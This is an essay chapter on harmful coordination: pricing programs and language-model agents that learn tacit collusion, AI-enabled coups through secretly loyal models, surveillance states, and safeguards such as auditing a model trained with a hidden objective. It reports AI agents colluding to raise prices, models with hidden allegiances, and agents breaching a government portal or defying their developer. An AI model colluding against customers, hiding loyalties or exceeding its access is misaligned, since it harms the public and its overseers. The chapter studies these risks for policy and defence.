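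## Concentrated power and collusion: when better coordination does harm

Firms that form a cartel and officers who carry out a coup have coordinated successfully, since they agreed on a joint plan and kept to it. In most of the earlier cases, nearly everyone affected by an agreement would have gained from it. When an agreement instead harms people who have no part in it, making coordination easier leaves them worse off.

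### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

A few firms that sell similar goods would all earn more if they all charged what a monopolist would, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Cartels solve this with secret agreements, which competition law bans. Firms can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects its rivals to match a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law rarely applies to it because the firms have made no agreement.

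Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software could learn tacit collusion by itself. They put two copies of a program in a simulated market, where each chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each choice is likely to be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one entry:

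new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate *α* sets the weight on new experience, and *δ*, which was 0.95, sets the weight on future profit. The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate.

The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. To measure the result, the researchers used the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured:

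Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the rival lowered its prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

This has the same structure as the arms control game, but here cooperation harms customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a similar market with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 a period at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at about 2.05 earns 0.34. With these payoffs, the right side of the earlier inequality, *d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), is 0.54. If sellers weight the next period at 0.95, the price cut doesn't pay as long as rivals respond within about 12 periods. Online shops can see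 one another's prices almost immediately, and this quick detection stabilises high prices just as it would stabilise an arms treaty.

The programs in the 2020 experiment learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle down at the midpoint of the settings. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, and about 20 months for one that changes them every minute. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale remains an open problem.

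### Language models as price setters

Language models remove most of that delay because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention that rivals might retaliate.

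The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought total profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without suspecting that the choice affected competition.

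To find out why, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so notes about avoiding price wars can raise prices. It is less clear how often they did so in the original runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. In an updated version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

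Language models can also divide a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold two products and chose how much of each to supply. They split the products between themselves without communicating.

Later experiments tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ, as real firms do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and changed one condition at a time.

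| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, much as theory predicts. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

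Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest version of each of four companies' models. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT captured none, but customers did not benefit, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from, and only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

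Of the three models that colluded, Gemini raised prices the most but earned the least, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. A court looking for the firm that raised the price would therefore find one that gained comparatively little from it.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines markets in which the cheapest seller takes every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the raw history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing at intervals moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of the high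 prices.

### Collusion outside the laboratory

The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that real firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which programs did not collude when they kept exploring at random often enough.

Another doubt is whether the threat of punishment is what keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the 2020 experiment and again got high prices. A single period of undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as before. But the best possible departure from the high price, which the researchers computed separately, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. On this account, prices stay high because the programs never find the better strategy. That is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' estimate that their programs gave up at most 1.2 per cent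 by not responding optimally, though the two studies may be measuring different things. Customers pay the same under either explanation, but the difference matters to a competition authority because a pattern that two programs happened to learn together is easier to disrupt than a deliberate threat. When the researchers paired programs from separate runs, coordination fell by 80 per cent.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the rise at 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted it. If the software had merely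 been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also could not see how the software worked, so it may have followed fixed rules instead of learning. The study shows that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but it does not show that learning programs taught themselves to collude there. Language models are newer still, and although Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI for pricing, there is little public data yet on the effects.

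American prosecutors have concentrated on a simpler arrangement, in which competitors feed private information to the same program. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' recent private data to set rents.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Large conspiracies often fail because someone refuses to take part or tells the authorities. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse keeps power distributed across society. If a leader could replace them with machines that always obeyed, he would no longer need their cooperation.

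South Korea shows how much that refusal can matter. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers acted slowly and avoided violence. Within hours, 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

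The public is safer when a plot needs many people, because any one of them can expose it. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or 0.7 per cent. If machines replace all but 20 of them, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Real officers, however, do not decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination problems, since officers want to join the side they expect to win. This is why plotters so often seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already succeeded. A commander of obedient machines would not have to persuade anyone that he was winning.

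Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

- Open loyalty: an army might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In a crisis they might obey an illegal order.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company could have one generation of models build a hidden allegiance into the next, until a compromised model reached the armed forces.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons to themselves.

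All three require AI far beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The first two also require governments to give such systems control over important institutions. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with fully autonomous machines, so the argument is a forecast. Engineers might design military AI to refuse illegal orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Forethought accepts this but expects commanders to resist letting machines refuse orders. Careful design would also be less likely during a war.

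The argument also complicates plans to slow AI development. Merging the leading companies into one government project would end the race between them, but Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is much greater when a single project is far ahead. It advises governments to avoid such a merger unless other risks make it necessary.

### Why AI may favour large organisations

Power could also concentrate without anyone planning a coup. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai asks what limits the size of companies. Larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more customers, but their staff have different aims and information, so managers have to supervise them, and departments compete with one another. Dai thinks these internal costs grow faster than the workforce. If a company's workers were copies of one AI system that served its chief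 executive, most of those costs would disappear and the company could profitably grow much larger.

In a simple model of an organisation, each worker adds *v* in value, and each pair of workers costs *c* to coordinate. With *n* workers there are roughly *n*²/2 pairs, so the net value is *vn* − *cn*²/2, which is greatest when *n* = *v*/*c*. If AI cuts *c* to a tenth, the best size for the organisation is ten times larger.

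The economic historians Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso offer some historical support in their study of how railways and the telegraph spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905. As it became easier for politicians in Washington to monitor distant officials, the federal bureaucracy grew and relied less on personal networks of trust.

Cheaper coordination can also help small organisations. Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to avoid the cost of bargaining in a market. If AI delegates make it cheap to find and supervise outside suppliers, a small firm can buy what a large one does for itself. The result depends on whether AI cuts coordination costs faster inside organisations or between them. In Dai's version, they fall faster inside, because copies of one system would have no conflicting interests to bargain over.

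It also assumes that the AI workers serve the person at the top. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated well but did not do what OpenAI wanted. A company of such workers might grow very large without its chief executive controlling it.

### States that become too strong or too weak

Both concentrated power and a weak state can threaten freedom. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that becomes too powerful turns despotic, and one that becomes too weak can't protect people from violence or from powerful private groups.

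*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this to AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. Such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Officials might use it to watch and control everyone, creating a "despotic Leviathan". Or companies and other private groups might become so much more capable than the government that it lost its authority, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

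There is already good evidence for the first danger. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app and reported in 2019 that the system flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door. According to a leaked government document, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and jailed another 706.

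This was very effective coordination. Within days, the platform flagged people, shared their details between agencies and sent officers instructions to act. One authority controlled every step, and nobody outside it could object.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, uses data from Chinese cities to test whether such technology strengthens a government politically. Local police bought more facial recognition after episodes of unrest. Good weather and other conditions that usually make protests more likely then had less effect on protests where police had bought more of it. The firms that won the contracts also became more innovative, so repression and technical progress supported each other.

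Democracies have misused automated monitoring too. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The correction came years too late for many families, but Xinjiang's residents had no parliament or free press that could force one.

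The evidence on whether AI makes states too weak is thinner and mixed. Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal only because the company reported it, 84 days later. But the US Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours with a single letter.

### Whether institutions should adopt AI

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond predicts that AI will weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because businesses adopt it faster than government offices do and constitutions restrict how officials may use it. For example, even a perfect lie detector would be of limited use to American police, because suspects have a right to stay silent, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Governments that are losing authority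 may then be tempted to clamp down. To avoid both outcomes, Hammond wants governments to adopt AI themselves, give up functions it has made obsolete and work out a new settlement with their citizens.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think adopting AI is the danger. Their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions* argues that courts, universities and the press work because people in them build up expertise, take responsibility for decisions and challenge one another. In their view, AI systems erode that expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from colleagues. For example, a university department that let software mark its essays might look more efficient each year while its staff gradually stopped discussing what good work is.

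Hammond's main evidence is historical, and it supports only part of his case. The telegraph study shows that information technology can change the size and form of government, but the government it examined grew stronger. He also thinks the internet destabilised political systems around the world and helped cause the Arab Spring. Poverty, police violence and food prices also contributed to those revolts, and several of the governments that survived them used the internet to tighten control.

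Some direct evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's claim about expertise comes from medicine. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The claim also fits with the invented studies that staff found in answers from the US drug regulator's AI assistant.

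But their conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions goes much further than this evidence supports. The language model that searched San Francisco's legal code, for example, does not seem to have weakened anyone's judgement, because it replaced a tedious search and left the decisions to people. Hammond is probably right that governments without such tools will fall behind the companies they regulate. Hartzog and Silbey's warning applies most to tasks through which officials learn their trade. An agency that automates those tasks could save time for years before it noticed that nobody could check the machine's work any more.

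### Bostrom's remedies and their critics

Bostrom raised the hardest version of the problem with his vulnerable world hypothesis. If a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city, a free society with weak police might not survive. One of his two remedies is extreme preventive policing, which he illustrates with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The other remedy is strong global governance.

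The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had never seen data showing a rising trend in the harm that individuals and small groups can do. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had compared weapons by destructive power per dollar and found nuclear weapons about equal to the AK-47 rifle. Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, and Hanson fears that planning around extreme scenarios could likewise make bad policy, partly because other extreme scenarios count against strong government.

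The lack of a past trend is a good reason not to claim that the world is already vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about the future, since Bostrom's argument is about one invention that breaks with the past. Hanson was also writing in 2018, long before an AI model could find a flaw in code that protects billions of devices and build a working attack on it.

One objection to global governance is that it could make mistakes permanent. In another 2018 post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson compares a united world to a person whose moods change from month to month. To live to 83, the person has to avoid a suicidal mood for a thousand months in a row. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a ruinous decision. A single world government would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a decision for a century. With ten independent governments, the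 chance that at least one avoided it would be 99 per cent.

This holds only if each government ruins only itself. If any one of the ten could destroy all the others, as with Bostrom's worst inventions, the chance that everyone survived would be 0.37^10, or about 1 in 20,000. So whether independence protects people depends on how far the damage spreads. Ten governments are much safer than one if the danger is a bad economic policy, but they may be much less safe if it is an engineered pandemic.

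World government could also end useful competition. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain. In China, which had a single ruler, the emperors ended the ocean expeditions of the early fifteenth century and no rival could continue them. If a world regulator banned a promising medicine or a safer kind of reactor, no country could try it and show that the ban was a mistake.

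The most serious objection to better coordination is that it could lead to tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian states softened partly because new leaders cared less about the ideology and could see that freer countries were richer. The leaders of a world state would have no freer countries to compare it with. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. There is little evidence for that number, but AI strengthens his reasoning, because machines could watch everyone and would keep enforcing the ideology.

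Bostrom gives these dangers only a short passage, though he concedes most of them. He says that better surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. A captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He treats the protection that policing and global governance would offer as one reason to support them. That reason grows stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but he does not claim that it outweighs the other considerations. Global governance could also stop short of a world state. A treaty with strong inspections for a few technologies would close part of the gap and leave countries free to differ on everything else.

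### Tools that favour defence

Some people hope to design coordination tools that help defenders more than conspirators. Forethought recommends that developers share powerful systems with several independent groups, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and publish what their models can do and how those models are meant to behave. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no individual can command enough of it to stage a coup.

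Some experimental evidence supports auditing. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that how much access companies give auditors matters a great deal. The test was easier than a real audit would be, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody had used a superior AI to hide it.

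The pricing experiments test some of the other ideas on a small scale. Keppo and colleagues found that giving one of two sellers less data on its rival's prices cut the price rise from 22 to 7 per cent. This gives some support to the restriction on shared data that prosecutors sought from RealPage, although that restriction would limit every landlord's data, not just one side's. Instructions not to collude are less dependable. They had an effect in one of the tests by Keppo and colleagues, but Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such instructions did not reduce collusion and outside enforcement did. Buying models from several suppliers is not a complete safeguard either, because a mixture of models sometimes colluded more than a single one.

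Making information public can harm the people it is meant to help. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, so that buyers could shop around. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because sellers could see who was offering secret discounts. Regulators can avoid this by collecting the same data without showing it to competitors. But the public and its representatives need to see more of a government's use of AI than a company needs to see of its rivals' business.

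Wide access makes a coup harder because many groups can check one another, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people, which is the problem that led Bostrom to consider mass surveillance. Anthropic compromised by sharing Mythos Preview only with selected partners, rather than keeping it inside the company or releasing it to the public. Access can also differ by task. A government could let every laboratory use software that screens DNA orders while restricting models that help design viruses.

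Secrecy is harder to limit because honest negotiators need it too. A confidential mediator that lets two governments explore a compromise would also let two companies negotiate a fixed price. Competition authorities have long relied on people involved in cartels to confess. After the US Justice Department promised in 1993 not to prosecute the first cartel member to do so, applications for this leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. An AI delegate can't be sent to prison and has no reason to confess. A law could require delegates to keep sealed records of their negotiations, which a court could open if it had grounds to suspect a cartel. Companies already keep records of this kind for financial trades. But nobody has yet shown that records of messages between two AI systems would reveal collusion if the systems colluded only by watching each other's prices.
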